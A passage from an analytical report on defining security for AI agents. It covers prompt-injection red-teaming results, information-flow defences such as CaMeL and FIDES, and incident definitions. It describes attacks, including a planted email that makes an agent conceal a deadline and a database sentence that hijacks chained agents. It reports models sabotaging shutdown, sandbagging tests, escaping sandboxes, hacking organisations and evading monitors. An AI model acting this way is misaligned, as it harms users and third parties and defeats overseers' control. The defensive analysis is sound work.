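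This agreement is useful evidence of what practitioners think, but the respondents were self-selected. Many sell cloud services, identity systems or security tools, and the trade associations asked for voluntary guidance. Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks have a commercial reason to prefer extending them, whether or not that would protect people better.

### CAISI's red-teaming results

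An operator who has to accept the remaining risk needs a way to measure it, usually the attack success rate. This is the share of attacks that succeed when a red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, makes many attempts. CAISI carries out voluntary red teaming of American agent products, according to NIST, and is developing tests for "agent hijacking", its name for indirect prompt injection.

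CAISI published its most recent large set of results with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. They analysed a public competition, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe how it worked:

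1. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. Each had an ordinary task, a harmful action for the attacker to cause, and one place where the attacker could plant text.
2. Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew the exact harmful action. They could try different texts, watch how the agent responded, and submit the ones that seemed to work.
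3. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether its final reply concealed this. An attack had to pass both checks.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarize urgent emails. A fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user never finds out.

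The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The table compares the models with the lowest and highest success rates. Every row except the last leaves out four scenarios from an initial round. For the last row, the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
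|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, concealed or not | 1–3% | about 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Collected attacks that succeeded in the rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts, but attackers broke it in 35% of scenarios, so a supplier and a critic could each truthfully cite a different figure. For the shop, the second row may matter more than the headline rate, because a customer whose record has leaked gains little if the agent's final message mentions the leak.

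### What a success rate does and does not establish

A success rate is most useful for comparing models in the same test. In the competition, the models' ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's rate and the number of people who attacked it. They also found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between robustness and general capability, so the shop shouldn't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack.

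The rate doesn't give the probability that a real attack will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools are available. But the participants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges, as someone who emails a support agent could. Developers have also released newer models since the 2025 ones tested. The competition used the organisers' scenarios, without the shop's own permissions and network limits, which might have blocked some of the successful attacks.

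Attack success rates also depend heavily on who chooses the attacks. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, participants made 1.8 million attacks, and over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. When the researchers built a benchmark from those data, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. The competition figure includes every clumsy attempt, while the benchmark was designed to be challenging.

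An attack written for a particular model can also show that an earlier result was far too optimistic. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model was the same in both measurements, so an organization that relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

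An average success rate doesn't show how serious each successful attack is. Across five harmful tasks, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. An operator who manages risk should weigh each task separately, because a rare theft of the whole customer database can matter more than many stray emails.

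The number of successful attacks that a supplier has found and trained against is even weaker evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which researchers at three universities, in Canada, China and Sweden, used two automated tools to attack the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The copy trained on the larger PISmith collection failed on up to 19 tasks, compared with up to 11 for the other copy.

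Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the attacking tools partly got stuck rewording tricks that had already worked. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With PIPETTE, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, though persistent attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A shop comparing suppliers would learn more from the number of distinct techniques each one tested than from the number of attacks.

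### The objection that agents differ in kind

Some computer scientists doubt that adapting existing cybersecurity practice is enough. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) call the field's current security models inadequate for autonomous agents. They wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, which makes this claim, for the Computing Research Association, which represents over 270 North American research organisations.

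Their argument is largely about assurance. Engineers normally catch major flaws through code review and testing, such as fuzz testing, in which they feed a program many unusual inputs and watch for failures. But an agent can respond in so many ways that a flaw may appear only under conditions nobody thought to test. The risk also depends on who is using the agent and for what, which is hard to predict when the agent acts autonomously. A compromised agent can also corrupt the decisions of others in its group within hours.

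*Agent Security RFI*, another response to NIST, argues that an organisation using an agent has to trust the agent's judgement as well as its execution. Traditional software executes predefined instructions, but an agent interprets its inputs and selects its own actions. The response adds that the field has no mature framework for this kind of trust.

Supporters of the risk-management view can accept most of this, and the two sides are fairly close on what to do next. In its response, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) agreed that traditional approaches are insufficient. It argued that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, but that the model and harness need additional defences. Greenstadt and colleagues want NIST's guidance for coding agents to build on its existing AI Risk Management Framework and to define human roles and approval steps.

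The objection is stronger for accepting the remaining risk. An operator can responsibly accept a risk only with some idea of its size, and the agencies that recommend this approach admit that the measurements are poor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that evaluations may be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and may only partly reflect real conditions. They warn that such gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

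Their answer is to limit the possible harm when nobody can estimate its probability well. They advise operators to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, expand their access in stages, and prefer actions that people can reverse. This works well for an agent that sorts public documents, but it helps much less in a hospital or a bank, where many of the most useful tasks involve sensitive data.

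### When the support agent is secure enough

The shop would first list what the agent could do and the harm each action might cause. It would then choose controls and decide which remaining risks to accept. The table below shows one possible result.

| Action | Main harm | Controls | Risk the shop accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer general questions | A wrong or embarrassing reply | No database access; staff check samples | Occasional mistakes |
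| Look up an order | Another customer's data leaks | Only the sender's record; replies only to the address on file | A leak to someone who has taken over a customer's email account |
| Issue a refund | Fraud | Staff approve each refund; a limit on the amount | Small frauds that staff miss |
| Delete a record | Permanent loss | The agent has no permission to delete | None from the agent's own account |

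Under the Five Eyes advice, the agent would begin by answering general questions and gain access to orders only after testing. The red team should know the shop's defences and attack its whole system, including the harness and mail server. The team should report results for each action separately and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. Even then, a strict reading of the advice might rule out letting the agent look up orders, because the records contain personal data. A shop selling garden tools could argue that its order histories aren't very sensitive, but an online pharmacy could hardly argue that.

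The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on the harm they could do. If the agent received 200 malicious emails a month and 0.5% of them succeeded, there would be about one successful attack a month. The shop might reasonably tolerate this if the worst outcome were a fraudulent £20 refund, but not if it were the theft of every customer's record. Because the 0.5% estimate could be wrong, the shop would do better to cap the loss from any single attack than to rely on the estimate being precise.

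The shop also accepts these risks partly on behalf of its customers, who would suffer from a leak but had no say in the decision. Another shop could follow the same guidance, tolerate ten times the risk and also call its agent secure. However, Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that even a voluntary NIST standard would probably become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and a condition for insurance. A shop that had accepted too much risk might then have to justify its decision to a court or an insurer.

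## The view that secure means limits enforced outside the model

Some computer security researchers want a stronger guarantee than a low rate of successful attacks. They consider an agent secure when ordinary deterministic software enforces a stated property, whatever text the model generates. For example, a shop's software might ensure that each customer's record is sent only to the address in that record. The shop can then tolerate a model that sometimes follows a planted instruction, because the software blocks the resulting email.

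Christodorescu and colleagues develop this view most fully. Their paper grew out of academic discussions at a 2025 workshop on secure AI agents, held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It is not an IEEE standard. They agree that developers should train models to resist attacks, but they compare relying on that training to relying on software being written so that it is always harmless and attack-proof. Fifty years of experience suggests that this strategy is unworkable. Engineers have instead built deterministic limits into the hardware, operating system and network, so that a flaw in one program does less damage. The paper identifies four difficulties in doing the same for agents.

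### A trusted computing base that works 99% of the time

The first difficulty is that the model is usually part of the trusted computing base, and its behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with modern processors, which let the operating system mark a region of memory as data. The processor never runs anything in that region as code, so other defences can rely on the marking. Training a model to treat emails as data is like a marking that works only with some probability. Nobody can prove that the model will always treat them as data, and attackers can use optimisation software to search for inputs that make it fail. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

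If a check stops 99% of attacks, the chance that it stops all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which gives the attacker the roughly 63% chance of success mentioned earlier. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. If the check is improved to stop 99.9% of attacks, the attacker needs about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success, which is a small obstacle if messages are free.

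Treating attempts as independent assumes that each has the same chance of success regardless of earlier ones. This is roughly true if an attacker sends varied messages without learning from the results, and the model's random sampling gives each one a fresh chance. It is a poor assumption for a deterministic filter, which will always block a message it has blocked before. CAISI's hijacking tests, described earlier, fall between these cases. At their average success rate, 25 independent tries would almost certainly have included a success, but about a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. An attacker can also do worse than the formula predicts if an operator notices the attempts and blocks the sender.

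### Policies, boundaries and instructions that change during the work

Policies are also harder to write for agents than for most software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent's user types a new task in ordinary language, and the right permissions depend on that task. For example, a task might require permission to comment on only one particular GitLab issue. Software might be able to predict the policy from the agent's context, but the context may already contain an attacker's text. Clearing the context before each new task avoids this problem but also removes everything useful the agent has learned. The shop's policy is easier to write than most because its support agent does the same few jobs every day, so someone can write the policy once.

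Another difficulty is where to enforce the policy. Android checks permissions when an app asks for a system service, and a request at that point has a clear meaning. Agents have no established equivalent, and some of their requests are only clicks and keystrokes. One research system checks a browser agent's web requests instead. Others make the agent write its plan as a program that software can analyse.

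Agents receive new instructions while they work, and some of them are useful. An agent summarising a software issue might read that it depends on a second issue and decide to summarise both. Text from a web page has then changed the agent's task, as it does in a prompt injection. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the text came from and how much it changed the task. Web browsers have a similar problem because pages constantly load code from other sites. Browsers limit what each script can do according to its source. An agent often can't establish the source of an instruction, and has no equally reliable way to limit its effects.

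Given these difficulties, Christodorescu and colleagues write that it is "unclear what the security assumption could be" for agents. A provable defence starts from such an assumption, which the designer takes as given. Much of cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. Operating systems assume that an attacker can't tamper with the trusted computing base. The paper still says that older methods can stop many attacks on agents.

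### What eleven attacks had in common

The paper supports that claim with 11 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, the coding agent Devin and the code editor Cursor. The 11 include the attacks on Claude Code and Amp described earlier. For each attack, the paper lists the security principles that the product violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
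|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data reaches only places that may receive it, and untrusted data doesn't control sensitive actions | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the parts that enforce the policy | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people, or agents, who fall for tricks | 1 |

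The counts add up to more than 11 because most attacks violated several principles. They don't show how common each weakness is, since the authors chose the cases, and one of them, Johann Rehberger, had reported ten of the 11. Still, every case involved information flow. Permissions alone would not have been enough to secure many of these agents, because they had legitimate reasons to handle sensitive data. For example, a coding agent may need a secret key to upload a program to one server, but permission to read the key doesn't prevent the agent from sending it to another server.

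A system with information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before the data can leave the system or influence an important action. CaMeL and FIDES are the two best-known designs that apply this to agents.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads any data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs programs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

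1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a three-line program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the channel.
2. The interpreter runs the first line, which fetches the channel's messages. It stores them in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The second line gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for Bob's address.
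4. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. The third line sends the message. Before running it, the interpreter applies a policy that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to this program, because the privileged model wrote it before the messages were fetched. But the attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. A policy against sending direct messages to addresses from untrusted sources would keep the message from going there. It would also block a legitimate message to Bob, since his real address comes from the same channel.

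In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks, so that several agents shared each task. They switched off the policies in step 5, so the test measured only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may be due more to the benchmark's fixed attacks than to the model.

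CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 industrial tasks from another benchmark. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These results suggest a substantial drop in performance, at least when several agents work together, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

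The remaining 0.2% of attacks all exploited the same weakness. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetches job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinates the work, and a third emails a summary to a colleague. Each agent runs CaMeL. The coordinating agent correctly treats the database text as untrusted, but then includes it in its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instructions. A sentence planted in the database can therefore make the third agent send an extra email to an outsider. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents that has a tool with untrusted output.

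The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and anything derived from a tool's output is passed separately as a variable. The interpreter rejects any request that mixes the two. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against this version, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The result means that a standard could not show that a group of agents is secure by certifying each one separately.

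### FIDES: labels that follow the data to each tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES. The planning model in FIDES can choose each step after the previous one, without a complete plan at the start, and the system labels everything it handles.

An integrity label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. Trusted and untrusted data together count as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

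{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

The harness then applies two main rules before a tool call:

- An action with real consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- Data may go to a recipient only if the recipient is on its list of readers.

In a simple version of this system, the planning model could take no important action after reading a stranger's email, because its whole context would then count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides data in a variable whenever adding that data to the context would make the context's label stricter. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or to a quarantined model without seeing its contents. It can also read the variable, but its later actions are then more tightly limited.

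Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Hiding data without enforcing the rules reduced the number of successful attacks from 152, for an ordinary agent without checks, to 21. Enforcing the rules stopped every attack, whether or not data was hidden, so the main benefit of hiding data was that the agent could complete more tasks under the rules. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

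| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES did better than the ordinary agent under the same rules in every area except travel, where many tools were safe to use with untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a company that switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES with GPT-4o would have completed only about half as many Slack tasks.

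Costa and colleagues reached this zero after removing cases that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks but that broke none of their rules, such as harmless Slack messages and altered text. They also labelled data as untrusted when at least one attack in the benchmark used that type of data. A real operator doesn't know in advance which types of data attackers will use, and would have to label more data as untrusted or risk missing an attack.

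### The support agent under information-flow control

Suppose the shop builds its support agent along the lines of FIDES, and a stranger sends the email from the first section, with its hidden request for another customer's record. The agent would process it like this:

1. The harness labels the body of the email as untrusted and hides it in a variable. The planner sees the shop's standing instructions and the sender's address, which the mail server has authenticated.
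2. The planner asks for the orders that belong to that address. The policy checker allows this because both the decision and the address come from trusted data. The harness labels the results as readable only by the shop and the sender.
3. The planner gives the email and the orders to the quarantined model and asks for a draft reply. This model reads the hidden instruction and may try to follow it, but it has no tools. It can only write a strange draft.
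4. The planner asks to send the draft to the sender's address. The checker confirms that the address is trusted and that the sender may read everything used in the draft, and the email goes out.

The attacker receives an odd reply that contains, at most, their own orders. The labels would also help if a bug in step 2 fetched a second customer's record. Only the shop is allowed to read both records, so the checker would stop the reply in step 4.

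Sometimes the planner's next step depends on whether a customer wants an order status, an invoice or a return, but reading the email would expose the planner to the hidden instruction. The quarantined model can instead choose one item from a fixed list, and the planner receives only that choice. An attacker could make the quarantined model choose the wrong item, but couldn't add "send me someone else's record" to the list. The FIDES paper suggests treating such short answers more leniently because they carry so little information, at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer.

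This design protects a specific property and doesn't prevent some kinds of harm. If the agent also wrote a daily summary of complaints for the manager, a planted email could make the quarantined model leave out the worst ones. No data would go to the wrong person and no unauthorised tool would run, so every check would pass. The labels also follow data only when it is directly copied or combined, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, or in what order, might still infer something about a customer.

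Systems of this type also assume that the planner's model, the user and the tools are trustworthy, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If the planner misunderstood the shop's instructions and decided to cancel an order, the first rule would allow it, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision. The rule about readers would still hold. So the claim that a property holds "whatever the model does" is true of only some rules in these systems, and a standard would have to specify which.

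### The objection that policies are hard to write and make agents less useful

Enforcement is only as good as the policy it applies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this by assuming the attacker has taken control of the model and can choose its tool call. In AgentDojo's four areas, 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy omitted a combination of actions it should have covered. In those four cases, the enforcement software worked as designed and would have kept allowing the same attacks until someone corrected the policy.

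It is also unclear who should write the policies. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users influence what an agent may do. They checked each system for little user effort, a formal basis for the policy, and deterministic enforcement. Every system had at least one of these qualities, but none fully achieved all three. The survey excludes CaMeL and FIDES because they apply the same policy to every user. A single policy suits a shop's support agent, which has only one operator, better than a personal assistant whose users disagree about who should see their data.

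Some tasks conflict with this approach. In about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Many of these tasks ask it to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which FIDES blocks on purpose. The approach is even harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because a planner that can't see the screen has little information to plan with. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had to relax FIDES so that the planner could ask yes-or-no questions about hidden data. Enough questions would reveal all the hidden data, so the researchers limited the number of steps.

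Strict labels also tend to spread. Nobody can trace exactly which inputs influenced a model's answer, so the answer has to carry the labels of every input. After enough steps, almost everything counts as sensitive. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that passed data to each other, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with connecting the agents directly.

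Spreading the work over more agents, or confining sensitive tools to a few of them, reduced the problem. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, since five fully connected agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that arranging the agents well can't fully solve the problem, and that systems also need safe ways to relax a label. Their simulation involved no language models and had no mechanism for relaxing labels, so it is better evidence of how labels spread under strict rules than of how many real tasks would fail.

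Defenders of the approach reply that its drawbacks are shrinking as models improve, which the CaMeL and FIDES results mostly support. They also object to critics comparing it with an unprotected agent that acts freely, since companies that worry about prompt injection rarely allow that. These companies make a person approve the agent's important actions, and Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should count those approvals too. A system with labels needs a person's approval only when it can't establish that an action follows the policy. On AgentDojo, even basic information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

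Kolluri and colleagues also built a successor to FIDES, called PRUDENTIA, that gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, partly because a user can approve a piece of data once. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can mark the email as trusted and let the agent complete all ten, where other designs would require ten approvals. But this makes the single approval more important, because a user who misses a planted instruction in the email gives the attacker's text the same standing as the user's own.

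CaMeLoT, the 2026 extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the privileged model's program for policy violations before any tool runs. Software maps every path the program could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which can write a better plan. The shop could use this to reject any plan that issues a refund before a member of staff has agreed. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops, and checks that depend on actual values, such as the refund amount, have to wait until the program runs.

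These replies are more convincing for the support agent than for a general assistant. The support agent has a narrow job, a database that already records who owns each order, and one operator who can maintain the policy, so the shop could realistically enforce a rule about who receives customer records and send unusual requests to staff. A general assistant that works across a user's email, files and browser has none of these advantages. Its operator would have to choose between a policy loose enough to miss attacks and one strict enough to block much of the work.

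## The view that secure means an agent stays within its authority even when nobody attacks it

Some researchers and government agencies consider an agent secure when it stays within the authority its operator meant to give it, whether or not anyone is attacking. On this view, it is a security problem if the shop's support agent misreads the shop's own instructions and cancels an order, even though no outsider is involved and the agent uses an account the shop gave it. Information-flow control would not prevent this mistake.

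The argument depends on the fact that an agent's permissions can be broader than its authority. The shop permits its agent to close support tickets, because most conversations end that way, but intends it to close only those it has answered. If the agent closes unanswered complaints to shorten its queue, the ticketing software records a valid account performing a permitted operation. A threat model limited to outside attackers would miss this, as it would miss the deleted complaints mentioned earlier.

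Agents have already exceeded their authority in tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed cases from the summer of 2026 in which their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same year, agents acted beyond their intended authority without escaping their sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent escapes, from authority failures, in which it misuses access it already has. A stronger sandbox helps prevent containment failures but does little to prevent authority failures.

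### The insider with valid credentials

Security teams call an employee who misuses legitimate access an "insider threat." NIST's request for information listed uncompromised models with misaligned objectives as a risk. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, applied the insider threat idea to agents in its reply, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026). The reply describes a "synthetic insider threat" as an agent that pursues misaligned objectives using access its operator granted.

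Mallah gives several reasons why ordinary defences would miss it. The agent's access is authorised, so defences against intruders don't block it. It has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely. It can gather data, passwords and influence through steps that are each allowed, so none triggers an alarm. The support agent, for example, might save a customer's address in its long-term memory each time it handled a ticket. Every lookup would be legitimate, but after a year the agent would hold a second copy of much of the customer database. Mallah therefore wants organisations to treat the accumulation itself as a warning sign.

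The filing's most worrying claim is that the same ability makes an agent useful and lets it evade oversight. An agent that understands an organisation well enough to do complex work in it could, in principle, also work out how the organisation monitors it and stay below the threshold for an alert. It could also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

The evidence for this last claim is indirect. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and other work in which models deliberately did badly on capability tests. These results suggest that models can resist control and recognise an evaluation, but they don't show an agent quietly gathering access inside a company for months. The accumulation argument is easier to accept because an agent that saves whatever looks useful could build up the same store of data by accident.

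Mallah extends the argument to groups of agents with the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there created a "religion" and hired humans outside normal channels, though none of their designers intended this. An operator who monitors each agent separately could miss behaviour that arises only when agents interact. One episode can't show how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that operators may need to set limits for a whole group.

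### Protecting the agent, its user and third parties

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) came out of a 2025 workshop that the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences held with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It gives a broader account of whom agent security should protect and divides the subject into three concerns.

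| Concern | Example involving the shop |
|---|---|
| Protecting the agent from outside compromise | An attacker tampers with a tool and takes control of the support agent |
| Protecting the assets and goals that a user entrusts to an agent | The agent reveals customer records, or pursues something other than good support |
| Protecting third parties from malicious agents | Criminals build their own agent and use it to attack the shop |

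Including the user's goals extends this view well beyond protecting data. Nichols and colleagues want developers to test before release whether agents respect limits on confidentiality and integrity. They also describe an "abstraction mismatch", in which traditional access controls are too crude for an agent's varied behaviour. The permission to close tickets is an example, since the software controls whether the agent can close a ticket, but the shop cares why the agent closes it.

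Their concern for third parties covers only agents that someone built to do harm. It leaves out a company's ordinary agent that damages an outsider while trying to finish its task. The agent's operator may be quite satisfied with that result.

Nichols and colleagues also point out that it is hard to say where an agent ends and its environment begins. They suggest that several nested boundaries may be necessary, for example around sub-agents, around all the agents one user controls, and around unknown agents outside. An operator has to draw these boundaries before it can define the agent's authority. If the support agent asks a parcel company's agent to do something the shop has forbidden, the shop's rules should specify whether that counts as a breach.

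### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The most precise version of this view is in the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cybersecurity. They define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence that meets these conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
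- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

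The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. Both can occur together, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, but either can occur alone. The table below applies the definitions to the shop.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
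|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the customer database through a flaw in the web server | Yes | No, because the agent did nothing |
| Planted text in an email makes the agent send out another customer's record | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| While tracing a lost parcel, the agent breaks into the parcel company's system unprompted | Yes, at the parcel company | Yes, at the shop |
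| The agent makes payments that nobody authorised | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A manager tells the agent to ignore complaints | No | No, because the operator gave the instruction |

The boundary is less clear in practice, because the US definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies. If the shop wrote its agent's limits into such a policy, the unauthorised payments might count as both. The new term is still useful for the problem Anthropic and Microsoft raised with NIST, that federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

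Prompt injection falls outside the definition because the agent is following an instruction, even though it comes from an attacker. The agencies also exclude hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model. These exclusions are practical because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the shop has to find the planted text, block its sender and protect whatever the attacker was trying to reach. After a control incident, there is no attacker to block, so the shop has to examine the agent's task, its training and the limits on it.

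When an agent emails a stranger, investigators may not know at first whether it was obeying a planted instruction or acting on its own. Only a good record of what the agent read can show which. Both causes may also contribute. The agencies say that an injection is not treated as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the term could still cover an agent that receives a malicious instruction and then goes well beyond it.

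### What the practices advise

The ten voluntary practices cover five stages of managing an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they focus particularly on models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards.

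Much of the advice on preparation is ordinary security practice, but some of it assumes that the agent itself may be the problem. Operators should expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. They should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents can't coordinate without permission, and look for ways an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unmonitored. They should also state the task's scope and restrictions clearly in the agent's instructions. This last step matters for the definition of a control incident because it makes implicit limits explicit, so an investigator can check them.

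In the detection stage, operators monitor for unexpected activity and test the monitors. Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. Companies may find this advice hard to follow. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on AI for this work because there is so much data. Mallah shares the agencies' concern and argues that an agent able to deceive a human evaluator could in principle deceive an AI one.

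It is less clear how much of this an ordinary business needs. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) writes that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to companies that don't test frontier models for hacking ability. The security executives Alspach interviewed still thought businesses can't assume a supplier's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. For the shop, a written scope and a quick way to suspend the agent would cost little, but a programme to stop someone copying model weights would make no sense.

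### One incident process or two

Most security teams already have a process for handling incidents, often based on NIST's guide SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the guide as meant for incident response teams in every organisation, but covering only cybersecurity incidents. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 to find out whether that scope was enough for AI.

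At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system, for example by prompt injection or by stealing the model. In an AI-induced incident, the system's use or malfunction causes harm. They planned to update cybersecurity practice for attacks and, separately, to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

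These categories don't exactly match the later definition of a control incident. For example, a criminal who uses a model to help build a weapon causes an AI-induced incident but not a control incident, because the model does what its user asks.

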